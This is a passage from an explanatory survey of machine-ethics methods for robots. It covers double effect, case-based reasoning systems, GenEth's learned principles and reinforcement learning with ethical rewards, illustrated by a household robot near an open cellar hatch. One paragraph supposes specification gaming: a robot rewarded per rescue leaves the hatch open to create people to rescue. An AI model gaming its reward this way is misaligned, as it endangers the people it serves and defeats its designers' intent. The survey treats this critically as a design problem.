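Dennis gives an example of such a mistake in the slides of a talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. A smart home applies double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means to a good end, during a fire at night. Turning on the lights carries a penalty of 1 point because it uses electricity, and getting people to safety is worth 10. But people need light to leave, so using electricity counts as a harmful means to the rescue, and the house leaves the lights off. The logic is correct, but the result could be deadly. Someone should have recorded the electricity use as an unintended side effect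 or as no harm at all. Dennis's group has also built Juno, a program that changes the ethical scores or rules when a stated condition becomes true, which could in principle set the penalty for using electricity to zero during a fire.

HERA's flexibility is most useful to people studying what each theory recommends. As Nallur and colleagues point out, it does not settle what the robot should do by itself when the theories conflict. Vivek Nallur proposes that the robot use the principle that the people affected by its decision prefer, which could differ from case to case. But in the hallway, the person most affected has not noticed the hatch, so the robot would need to have stored their preference beforehand. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, who contributed to the same paper, believe that any two of the main ethical theories contradict each other, and admit that they have no solution ready to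 recommend.

### What a built-in system gains and loses

A built-in system has better access to the agent's reasons. It cannot apply the doctrine of double effect to "move left" alone, because the verdict depends on the purpose of the movement. A planning agent has the goal, the steps and the connections between them, while a separate layer has only what the controller sends. That can include the current goal, as in the 2019 Bristol layer, but the designers have to make the controller send everything the layer will need. Access to the agent's goals does not fully solve the problem, however. Dennis doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory account of what it means for a machine to intend one outcome and merely foresee another.

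Ethics built into the agent can also shape plans earlier. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) describes an agent that considers norms and other constraints while planning its tasks. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans, and studied how much computation such judgements require. Judging whole plans matters because a series of harmless steps can add up to harm. A robot might open the cellar hatch, fetch a bottle, carry it to the kitchen and start pouring. A check of each step might find nothing wrong, but the plan leaves an open hatch in a hallway, where someone could fall in. A planner that counted the open hatch as a harm would add a step to shut it.

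A separate layer is easier to test independently than rules scattered through a planner, which are harder to isolate. ETHAN is easier to test than most built-in systems because its policy is a separate list, and its developers have used model checking to confirm that the agent follows it. Their checks of the ranking do not cover the assumption that the ordinary plans are ethical, which needs checking separately. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu can claim that every action follows from a formal proof, but the smart home example illustrates that a valid proof can still lead to disaster if the situation is badly described.

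In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that models a system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and checks the model automatically. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what such checks should look for, given that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting values from the people concerned is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

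An agent that learns can also change after its engineers have tested it. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) proposes that logical agents check themselves while running. The designer specifies a property, the period in which it should hold, and a remedy if it fails. For example, a household robot might have to warn a person within one second of detecting them near an open hatch. If it fails to do so, it must drop its errand and sound an alarm. Such a check can inspect the agent's internal state and replace a faulty component. But the checker runs inside the agent, so some faults could disable both. Costantini also suggests that an agent might override built-in behaviour that conflicts with ethical rules it has since learned, though this could discard good rules as well as correct bad ones.

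A separate layer is also usually easier to move to another robot. Alves and colleagues kept their ethical agent apart from the driving program partly so that it could eventually monitor several cars, though it might then give conflicting recommendations to two cars at the same junction. An ETHAN policy is easy to copy, but the selection rule is part of a specialised agent language, so a robot programmed in another language would need a new implementation. An ethical operating system would in principle serve every robot that ran it, but each module would need a logical description of its duties, prohibitions and knowledge, either supplied with the module or generated by a tool. Producing that description seems feasible for a module made of explicit rules and much harder for a trained network.

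## Reasoning from decided cases, and learning a principle from them

People often agree about a particular case before they agree about a rule. Most would want the household robot to stop someone who is about to walk into an open cellar hatch, but they might disagree about when a robot may block an adult's path. Designers can use such agreement in two ways. In case-based reasoning, a program compares a new situation with stored cases that people have already decided. In inductive logic programming, a program searches for a general rule that fits the decided cases, and a robot can then apply that rule just as it would apply one written by a programmer.

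### Comparing a new case with old ones

Case-based reasoning works in a cycle. In the hallway, it might go like this:

1. **Describe the new case.** The person is heading for the hatch and has not noticed it, and the robot can reach them in time.
2. **Retrieve similar cases.** The program finds two. In one, a robot rightly stopped a visitor from stepping onto a wet floor. In the other, a robot wrongly blocked an owner who was going down to the cellar for wine.
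3. **Map the similarities and differences.** The visitor was also unaware of the danger, but a wet floor is less dangerous than a hatch. The owner was walking towards the same hatch, but knew it was open.
4. **Report the result.** The program lists the reasons that carry over from each case.

The third step is the hard one. A program that counted shared objects would match the new case with the wine case, because both contain a cellar and an open hatch. The relevant similarity is that the person doesn't know about the danger.

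Philosophers call this way of reasoning casuistry. Medical ethicists had recently revived it when McLaren and Ashley wrote *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), which quotes a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. For each available option, the reasoner finds a paradigm case in which that option would clearly be right, then asks which paradigm the current case most resembles. If one option is to block the person's path, its paradigm might be pulling someone out of the way of a car.

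### Truth-Teller

McLaren and Ashley's program, Truth-Teller, handles the mapping and reporting steps. It receives descriptions of two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short comparison of them. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

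Each description is a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for those actions. The program draws on a hierarchy of about 80 relationships, such as lawyer and client, and a hierarchy of reasons under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. It then works in four phases:

- **Alignment** pairs up the reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ, but both come under fairness, so the program matches them.
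- **Qualification** adjusts their strength. A client depends on a lawyer more than a rival team depends on a coach, so fairness is a stronger reason for Victor to tell the truth.
- **Marshalling** selects the points worth making for this kind of pair.
- **Interpretation** turns them into prose.

In the program, reason X is stronger than reason Y if X's consequences are more critical, or if X rates higher on at least one of four other qualities (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and lower on none. If each reason rates higher on a different quality, the second test leaves them unranked, so the program does not need a rule for how much trust outweighs a given amount of altruism.

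For Victor and Terry, the program gives arguments on both sides without concluding what either man should do. The client's trust gives Victor a stronger basis for telling the truth. Terry, however, would set an example of honesty for children and has little to gain from silence. He also has no selfish reason for speaking up, whereas Victor might be seeking goodwill.

Truth-Teller also detects some pairs of dilemmas that it shouldn't compare closely. In a third dilemma, a murderer asks Josh where the next intended victim lives. Truth-Teller reports that this dilemma is difficult to compare with Victor's because Josh's decision is life-critical and Victor's isn't, and it produces no argument about who has the better case for honesty.

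Five ethicists graded the results from 1 to 10, as if they were marking short answers by undergraduates. They read 20 of the program's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two that a medical ethics student and a law professor had written. They knew that people had written some of the texts and a program the others, but not which. In a second test, they graded five comparisons between Victor's case and other cases.

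| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One human text had the highest average score on all three measures, but two of the program's texts scored higher than the other human text on all three. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program was "somewhat successful", which seems fair. Two human texts are too few for a firm comparison, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Strong, whose procedure helped inspire the work, was also one of the graders.

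The ethicists' criticisms are more useful than their marks. Several complained that the program treated every fact as fixed and did not test hypothetical changes. A person might ask, for example, whether Terry's decision would change if the player were three years over the limit. They also questioned some of the abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of benefit.

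### SIROCCO and the meaning of a principle

Truth-Teller needs a person to choose the cases it compares. McLaren's next system, SIROCCO, retrieves cases itself. Given a new dilemma in engineering ethics, it looks for relevant principles from professional codes and for earlier cases that an ethics board has decided. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes the system's purpose as helping engineers and students analyse new cases.

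SIROCCO is based on a theory of how abstract principles acquire a definite meaning. A principle such as "protect the public" does not specify which facts it applies to, so a program can't deduce a verdict from it alone. However, when a board explains a decision, it links the principle to particular facts, such as an engineer keeping quiet about a cracked beam. Over the years, these links accumulate and define the principle "extensionally", meaning by its examples. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000) reports that the idea came from a study of hundreds of professional ethics opinions.

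*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) tested whether these links help a program predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new case. SIROCCO did better with the links than without them, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. This is good evidence that a board's reasoning contains information that its choice of words doesn't. But the test measured only whether SIROCCO found relevant material, and relevant precedents can support opposite conclusions.

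A recent successor, ProEthica, uses large language models to analyse cases from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, reports that in preliminary tests the system found relevant precedents and produced structured analyses. Language models have not removed the old retrieval problem. They can turn two texts into numerical representations and measure how close these are, but *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (2027) notes that the resulting score doesn't show which aspects of the cases are related. Two cases might score high because both involve a cellar, or because in both the person is unaware of the danger.

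All these systems advise people rather than control robots. Rauch likewise describes SIROCCO as designed to assist human decisions. An engineer has time to read three precedents and reject two of them, while a robot has perhaps a second to choose a single action. The robot would also have to describe its surroundings in the program's terms by itself, whereas Truth-Teller was given such descriptions.

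### From cases to a principle

Anderson, Anderson and Armen's MedEthEx moved from comparing cases to extracting a rule from them. It dealt with patients who refuse treatment, such as Nallur's example of someone who turns down an antibiotic that could save their life. A nurse could accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx described such dilemmas using three duties, which gave 18 possible combinations. From four training cases, it learned a principle that covered the other 14.

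MedEthEx only advised, and the nurse could ignore it. Nallur notes that nobody tested it with users in a real setting.

Its successor, GenEth, can learn a principle for any kind of dilemma through a dialogue with ethicists (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). The ethicists provide example cases, each with two possible actions, and label the preferable one. They also score both actions on the relevant ethical features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature comes with a duty to minimise or maximise it, and the scores measure how far an action satisfies that duty (positive) or violates it (negative).

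GenEth works only with the differences between the two actions' scores. Write Δ*d* for the first action's score on duty *d* minus the second's. A principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets minimum values for some of these differences:

**Action *a* is preferable to action *b* if, for at least one clause, every Δ*d* reaches that clause's minimum.**

Inductive logic programming finds the minimums. The rule must accept every labelled case and reject its opposite, which GenEth makes by swapping the two actions. For example, if blocking the person is preferable to carrying on, the rule must not rank carrying on above blocking.

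### A rule from four hallway cases

Suppose the household robot can either block someone's path or carry on to the fridge. In these invented cases, the ethicists score each action first on preventing harm and then on respecting autonomy:

| Case | Block | Carry on | Preferable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person hasn't noticed the open hatch | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | Block | (4, −2) |
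| 2. The owner knows it is open and is fetching wine | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | Carry on | (−1, 2) |
| 3. The hatch is shut | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Carry on | (0, 2) |
| 4. The person hasn't noticed a wet patch on the floor | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Block | (2, −2) |

The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's. Reversing the signs gives the four opposites that the rule must reject: (−4, 2), (1, −2), (0, −2) and (−2, 2).

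The search starts with the most general rule possible, whose minimums are so low that it accepts everything. It then raises them only as far as necessary:

1. Among the opposites, the highest difference on harm is 1. Requiring at least 2 on harm therefore rejects all four. This clause accepts cases 1 and 4 but loses cases 2 and 3.
2. A second clause has to recover cases 2 and 3. Because case 2 has −1 on harm, the minimum for harm can't be higher than −1. Setting it there rejects (−4, 2) and (−2, 2).
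3. The opposites (1, −2) and (0, −2) still pass this second clause. Requiring at least −1 on autonomy rejects them and keeps both cases.

The learned rule is:

**Prefer *a* to *b* if Δharm prevention ≥ 2, or if Δharm prevention ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.**

Under this rule, the robot may override someone if doing so prevents substantially more harm. Otherwise it should choose an action that is not much worse on either count. None of the ethicists wrote the rule, but anyone can read it. If the robot stops someone at the hatch, it can trace that decision to the first clause and to cases 1 and 4, which the clause came from.

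This ability to explain itself is one reason Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming over statistical methods. Another is that ethicists agree on few cases, and statistical methods usually need many examples. They also rejected simple weights on duties, and say they had formally proved in earlier work that weights cannot capture how duties interact.

### What the published rule leaves undecided

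Anderson and Anderson worked through a similar example for a car that can take control from its driver. In one of their six cases, the driver is speeding to a hospital, and the car should leave them alone. In another, the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. From the six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

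- It is at least one point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better at preventing a collision.
- It is at least one point better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is at least one point better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse on imminent harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of staying in lane, the driver's autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm.

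This principle agrees with all six cases but has surprising gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a person, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control satisfies the first condition because it keeps the car in its lane, while leaving the driver alone satisfies the third because it spares the person. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, so GenEth treats them as equally good.

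Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases will not cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. The swerve would make a good seventh case. GenEth also suggests what kind of case might refine the principle, but an ethicist has to supply the case and judge it.

Anderson and Anderson also intend a principle to sort a robot's options consistently, but the small hallway rule can fail to do so when options nearly tie. If three actions have equal scores on autonomy and scores of 0, 1 and 2 on preventing harm, each ties with its neighbour, but the third beats the first. The Bristol layer's ordering would have the same problem if it ignored small differences. An additional case could correct the hallway rule so that a one-point difference in preventing harm counts when everything else is equal.

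### How often ethicists agreed with GenEth

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five did on 17 of them.

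The 88% agreement includes the answers of the project's own ethicist, one of the five, who agreed with the system every time. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The least convinced ethicist agreed on 75% of the questions. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, which it had to get right by construction. Agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists accept the original verdicts, but not that the learned rule generalises. Only the remaining 11 or so questions test generalisation. In the driving test, just two of the eight questions were new.

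The disagreements were mostly about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson find this reassuring, because they think designers are less likely to give such a sensitive decision to a machine. They also suggest that agreement would rise if the questions referred more clearly to the relevant ethical features. It probably would, but the test would be less useful. Part of the ethicists' job is to notice features that the system has missed, and a question that lists the system's features discourages them from looking for others.

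### A learned principle above a robot's controller

A principle from GenEth can do the same job as hand-written rules. An engineer could replace the ordered rules in the 2019 Bristol layer with learned inequalities and keep its simulator, planner and log. The simulator and other modules would score each candidate action on the ethical features, and the layer would use the learned principle to pick an action that no other beats. The log would record which clauses determined the choice.

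GenEth learns its rules in sessions with ethicists, so the robot could run a fixed set of inequalities that engineers could inspect before the robot entered the house. A robot can therefore have an ethical layer whose rules are learned, since where the rules came from doesn't determine where they act.

According to Dennis and Fisher, Anderson, Anderson and Vincent Berenz connected GenEth to a simulator for the Nao robot in 2016. The simulated robot looked after a patient and repeatedly chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding the patient to take medication, and notifying an overseer of a problem. GenEth's principle compared the actions on features such as harm, good, autonomy, keeping commitments and the robot's readiness.

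Researchers call a robot that chooses its actions this way a value-driven agent. Its principle governs more decisions than most ethical layers do. Arkin's governor applies its rules only when the drone is about to fire, but this robot uses its principle even to choose when to charge. Anderson and Anderson justify this by arguing that very basic choices have an ethical side, since staying active uses energy and shortens the machine's life. In this respect the design resembles the global systems, in which every decision is an ethical one. But Anderson and Anderson also propose using principles as an "overarching control mechanism" for unanticipated behaviour, which is closer to the role of a separate layer.

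There is less evidence from physical robots. *EthEl*, a page by Franz Inc., which supplied the researchers' programming software, states that the researchers had "for the first time programmed a robot to act based on an ethical principle". The page gives no trials or failure rate, so it supports only the claim that such a robot can be programmed.

A physical robot would also have to score the features itself, whereas Dennis and Fisher observe that GenEth assumes the information is already in a suitable form. A consequence engine could supply the hallway rule's score for harm, but not its score for autonomy.

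### When the features are wrong

A learned principle can only use the features people have given it. Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth starts without a fixed list of features and can reveal when one is missing. If two cases have the same scores on every feature but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists must then add a feature that separates the cases, widen the range of scores, or change one of the verdicts.

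For example, suppose the person approaching the wet patch has told the robot never to block their way. The ethicists decide that the robot should now carry on, although the scores are the same as in case 4. They could resolve the contradiction by adding a feature for keeping commitments. Alternatively, they could decide that ignoring an explicit request is a more serious violation of autonomy, and score autonomy −2 for blocking and 2 for carrying on. The new case then has a difference of (−2, 4).

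This is an advantage over writing the rules by hand, because users of the program have to explain why the two cases differ. But the program detects a missing feature only when someone enters a case that conflicts with another. If nobody thinks of the person with the standing request, users won't notice that the rule is incomplete.

Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave time and probability out of the principle. They treat them as "meta-features" that affect an action's scores, so other parts of the robot would have to account for them when scoring. This keeps the principle short, but it moves a difficult ethical judgement into the scoring, where it is harder to see. A one-in-ten chance of a fatal fall might get the same score as a certain bruise, and someone reading the principle couldn't tell.

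### When the experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson want every principle to have a consensus of ethicists behind it, and they expect one in many of the areas where robots will work. They argue that people agree more easily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. When ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help to show whether they see different features in a case, score the same features differently, or give them different weight. In the hallway case, two ethicists who disagree about blocking an adult might discover that they differ only on how dangerous the hatch is, which a measurement could settle.

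Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not decide questions on which ethicists still disagree. A program that advises a nurse can leave such questions to the nurse. This is harder for a robot in motion. If ethicists can't agree on whether it should block someone's path, the robot will still either block it or not, and refusing to decide amounts to continuing what it was doing. The designers could choose a cautious fallback, such as calling out a warning, but they would have to choose it in advance and defend it like any other rule.

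It also matters whose agreement counts. Five ethicists may agree that a robot should override an adult who is about to slip, while the elderly people who live with such robots might rather risk a bruise. The method allows designers to ask those people to label the cases, but Anderson and Anderson rely on professional ethicists.

### When the situation is unlike any stored case

GenEth deliberately learns the most general rule that fits its cases, so the rule also gives answers about situations that nobody has labelled. Anderson and Anderson call these answers "provisional". The person who never wants to be blocked shows how much depends on that word. With the wider scores for autonomy, the search has to tighten the hallway rule's first clause and add a third:

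- Δharm prevention ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ −3
- Δharm prevention ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δautonomy ≥ 3

The principle now gives the correct answer in all five cases. But the same person, with the same standing request, might walk towards the open hatch without noticing it. Carrying on scores four points lower than blocking on preventing harm and four points higher on autonomy, so it satisfies the third clause, while blocking satisfies none. The robot therefore lets the person fall, because it applies a clause derived from the ethicists' decision that it should let the person step on a wet patch.

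A weighted sum, with 1.5 for harm and 1 for autonomy, also fits all five cases, but it would make the robot block the person at the hatch. It would not always do better, but it shows that the cases alone don't determine the rule. The robot's behaviour also depends on the method of generalising from the cases, which the ethicists who labelled them may never have considered.

A new case about the hatch would correct this rule if someone thought of it before the accident. Case-based reasoning offers another safeguard. Truth-Teller could report that Victor's dilemma and Josh's were hard to compare, whereas a list of inequalities applies to any pair of scores. Since GenEth keeps its training cases, a robot could check how closely they match the current situation before relying on the rule. At the hatch, it would find that its only precedent for honouring the request involved a much smaller danger.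 It could then shout a warning or call for help, if its designers had given it either option.

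## Learning ethical behaviour from rewards and human judgements

GenEth learns from cases and produces a list of inequalities that people can read. Other methods produce no readable rules and store what they learn as a table or network of numbers. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error and loses points for harm. A robot can also consult a model trained on a large number of human moral judgements. Vishwanath (2024) noted a clear trend in machine ethics towards reinforcement learning.

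### Rewards, policies and a weight

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the robot's situation, such as where the robot, the person and the open hatch are. An action is something the robot can do in that state. After each action, the robot receives a number called a reward. A policy maps every state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The robot looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

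One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The value of a successful rescue passes back to earlier states one step at a time, so the robot learns to leave its route while the person is still several metres from the hatch. It would have to learn this in a simulator, because it learns by trial and error, which includes letting people fall.

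A robot rewarded only for delivering drinks has no reason to make the detour. The usual remedy is to add an ethical reward, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the task reward. Suppose that driving past the person earns 5 more task points than the detour and incurs an ethical penalty of 1:

| Policy | Task reward | Ethical reward | Total if *w* = 4 | Total if *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the person | 10 | −1 | **6** | 4 |
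| Make the detour | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** |

The detour is the best policy only if *w* is greater than 5. At exactly 5 the policies tie, and training could produce either.

The weight must be larger if the designers deduct the point only when someone falls. If half the people notice the hatch in time, the average penalty for driving past is 0.5, and the weight must exceed 10. If only one in a hundred falls, it must exceed 500. Designers can avoid this by penalising the robot whenever it drives past someone in danger, but they then need a way to detect this during training.

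The early Bristol robots risked the same trade with their weighted sums. They applied the weights each time they chose an action, whereas a learning robot applies them during training and then uses the resulting policy in the house.

### Finding a weight that is large enough

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) worked out how to calculate the weight of the ethical reward instead of guessing it. This reward has two parts. The robot loses a point for each norm it breaks, by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done. It also gains up to a point for a praiseworthy action, even if no norm requires it. In the hallway, a norm might oblige the robot to call out a warning, while standing in the person's way might earn praise.

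They tested the method on a small simulated game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Reaching the destination earns 20 points and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs one ethical point, and using the bin earns one. Three policies are each the best for some range of weights:

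| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit anyone, but don't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Each policy's total is its task value plus *w* times its ethical value, which gives a straight line when plotted against *w*. The most ethical policy has the steepest line, so it eventually overtakes the others. The designers can find where by comparing it only with the second most ethical policy. The most ethical policy's total, 0.59 + 0.24*w*, exceeds the second's, 1.43 + 0.12*w*, once *w* is above 7.

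The researchers proved that such a weight always exists, and that with it every optimal policy is ethical, under certain conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- At least one policy breaks no norms and also earns as much praise as any policy can.
- The norms do not contradict each other.
- The agent's learning algorithm actually finds the optimal policy.

Q-learning met the last condition in the rubbish game, settling on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. That condition is harder to meet in a house, where the robot learns from camera images and has to approximate. Even in the game, with the weight of 7.1 that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give as a solution, always using the bin totals 2.294 and the next-best policy totals 2.282, so a learner that is off by one per cent could settle on the wrong policy. The researchers want the smallest sufficient weight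 because it changes the original task least, but a weight of 20 would widen the gap from 0.012 to 1.56, which seems worth the larger change to the task.

The condition about contradictory norms excludes moral dilemmas. The researchers borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a person would. This may excuse a robot that saves one person rather than another, but it does not cover the e-puck robot of 2014, which turned back and forth between two proxy humans and often saved neither.

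The guarantee also depends on the reward the designers chose. If the robot earns a point for every rescue, it has a reason to leave the cellar hatch open so that there will be people to rescue. By the definition above, that policy could count as the ethical one unless a norm forbids it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the agent scores well in a way its designers did not want.

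### Several values at once

A household robot has to respect more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several ranked values. Its example is a driverless car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (reaching its destination). The car learns different behaviour depending on how these values are ranked. The method finds rewards that produce the behaviour that fits a given ranking, but people still have to supply the ranking.

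An alternative is to postpone that decision. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) accept that it is difficult to define a formula for how much people care about each value. They compute every policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves on it in one value without doing worse in another. If three policies score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, the first is excluded because the second beats it on both, and the people in charge choose between the other two. In the household, the family might choose between a robot that interrupts them often and one that rarely does but misses more hazards. With many values, the list of policies could grow too long to read.

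Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) avoid the list by asking for preferences during training. Their system, MORAL, learns from demonstrations of different social norms, keeps a range of possible weights for those norms, and uses the preferences to tune the agent. They tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which the norms conflict.

The Pareto method compares policies on each value separately, but methods that add values together with weights need a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* notes that it is often unclear how to build this scale when the rewards come from different ethical theories. A utilitarian might score a fall as −10 and a bruise as −2, but a theory that forbids deception has no obvious number for a lie that would have prevented the fall. The number the designers pick will determine some of the robot's choices.

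### Ethical on average

A policy that maximises average reward can still behave badly in some episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this problem in Craftax, a survival game. In one version, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counted as a violation. Such creatures are easy food, and an agent trained without ethical penalties killed at least one in 95% of episodes.

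They compared several training methods, including a weighted penalty, a limit on the average number of kills, and a limit of one kill per episode. Under the per-episode limit, the game score counted almost fully until the agent exceeded one kill, after which it counted for almost nothing.

| Training method | Mean game score | Kills per step | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
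|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 35.3 | 0.0030 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 0.0016 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit in each episode | 34.2 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The large gap between 13.8% and 0.4% somewhat overstates the advantage of the per-episode method. The weighted agent in this comparison had a very low weight and killed nearly twice as often on average, so its average already indicated some of the risk. The agent in the middle row is a fairer comparison because its average was about the same as the per-episode agent's, yet it exceeded one kill three times as often. In a second version of the game, where the violation was cutting too much wood, the difference was larger, at 55% of episodes against 10%, though one of the training runs there collapsed.

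High weights did remove nearly all the killing, but they lowered the game score by about 16%, and the other methods lost roughly as much to reach near-perfect behaviour. This fits the 2022 guarantee. The danger is a moderate weight that gives a tolerable average but still allows some harm. The results come from a preprint, with three training runs per setting in a single simulated game, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about robots. The argument behind them still applies, because a robot's later good conduct does not help someone who has already fallen into the cellar.

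Singh and colleagues used only penalties, with no reward for good deeds, so that earning ethical points would not become a goal in itself. Training a robot this way removes its reason to leave the hatch open, but also any reason to do more than avoid penalties.

### An agent that can ask

In the systems described so far, the designers knew what to reward. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed an agent that has to learn this. In their model, one true ethical utility function scores actions in each situation, but it is hidden from the agent. The agent holds beliefs about the function and updates them from evidence, such as people's answers, feedback or behaviour. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Gathering evidence is itself an action, and it is worth taking if the likely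 gain in utility from better choices later is greater than the utility lost in gathering it.

In their simplest example, a deliberately absurd one taken from Stuart Armstrong, an agent assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that it is ethical to bake a cake for one person, or that it is ethical to kill three people. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5, killing straight away 1.5, and asking first 2, so the agent asks. Asking is sensible, but if the answer is "killing", the agent kills three people, because it has no ethical standard apart from what its companion tells it.

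In the other example, which is closer to a household robot, someone sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route goes through the fire and has a 70% chance of destroying the robot, while the long route is safe for the robot but may leave the object to burn. The robot doesn't know whether the person values the object or the robot more. The short route is worth 6.5 if they prefer the object and −11 if they prefer the robot, and the long route is worth 5.7 either way. Asking the person which they prefer subtracts 0.5 from the value.

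Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. Their printed values don't quite support this. If both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth at most −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking. Asking is better only if the robot already believes there is more than about a 63% chance that the person prefers the object. The general idea still holds, since the value of a question always depends on what the robot already believes.

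The idea is attractive in the hallway case, where the robot is unsure whether the person knows about the hatch and could ask. If the person is at the far end of the hall, asking does little harm and may spare a competent adult from being blocked. If they are one step away, they could fall while the robot waits for an answer, so it should act on its best guess. An ordered list of rules could include both responses, but someone would have to write the condition for choosing between them. With this approach, the choice follows from how bad and how likely each outcome is, if the designers have those right.

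Computing the best policy for such a problem is impossible in general if there is no limit on how far ahead the agent must look, and impractical even with a limit. Abel and colleagues therefore call for approximate methods with a known maximum error.

### The argument from coverage

The main argument for learning is that it covers situations nobody wrote a rule for. Abel and colleagues object that a rule-based system cannot reason about conditions missing from its knowledge base, and expect fixed principles to fail in new situations. For example, a rule about hatches would not apply to a missing stair. A robot trained in thousands of varied simulated houses might learn to respond to any drop in the floor, and to cues that are hard to put in a rule, such as the way people walk when looking at a phone.

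This argument is strong for perception, where hand-written rules have a poor record, but weaker for ethics. Nallur notes that the designer of a learning agent still has to create the ethical utility function, and that the agent must be able to infer the right behaviour from what it observes. The world in the burning-room example has only five yes-or-no facts and a hand-written reward function, which is no broader than a small rule base. In the rubbish game, the agent learned to comply with norms that were also written by hand, which is useful, but it did not discover new ones.

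Designers could have the robot infer ethics from human behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that this aligns the robot with human habits, which may not be ethical. If family members often step around each other near an open hatch without speaking, a robot that copies them will do the same.

A learned policy can also appear to cover more situations than it does, because it returns an action in every state, including states unlike any in its training, without indicating that the action may be unreliable. With a rule base, it is at least possible to see when no rule applies.

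### Models trained on moral judgements

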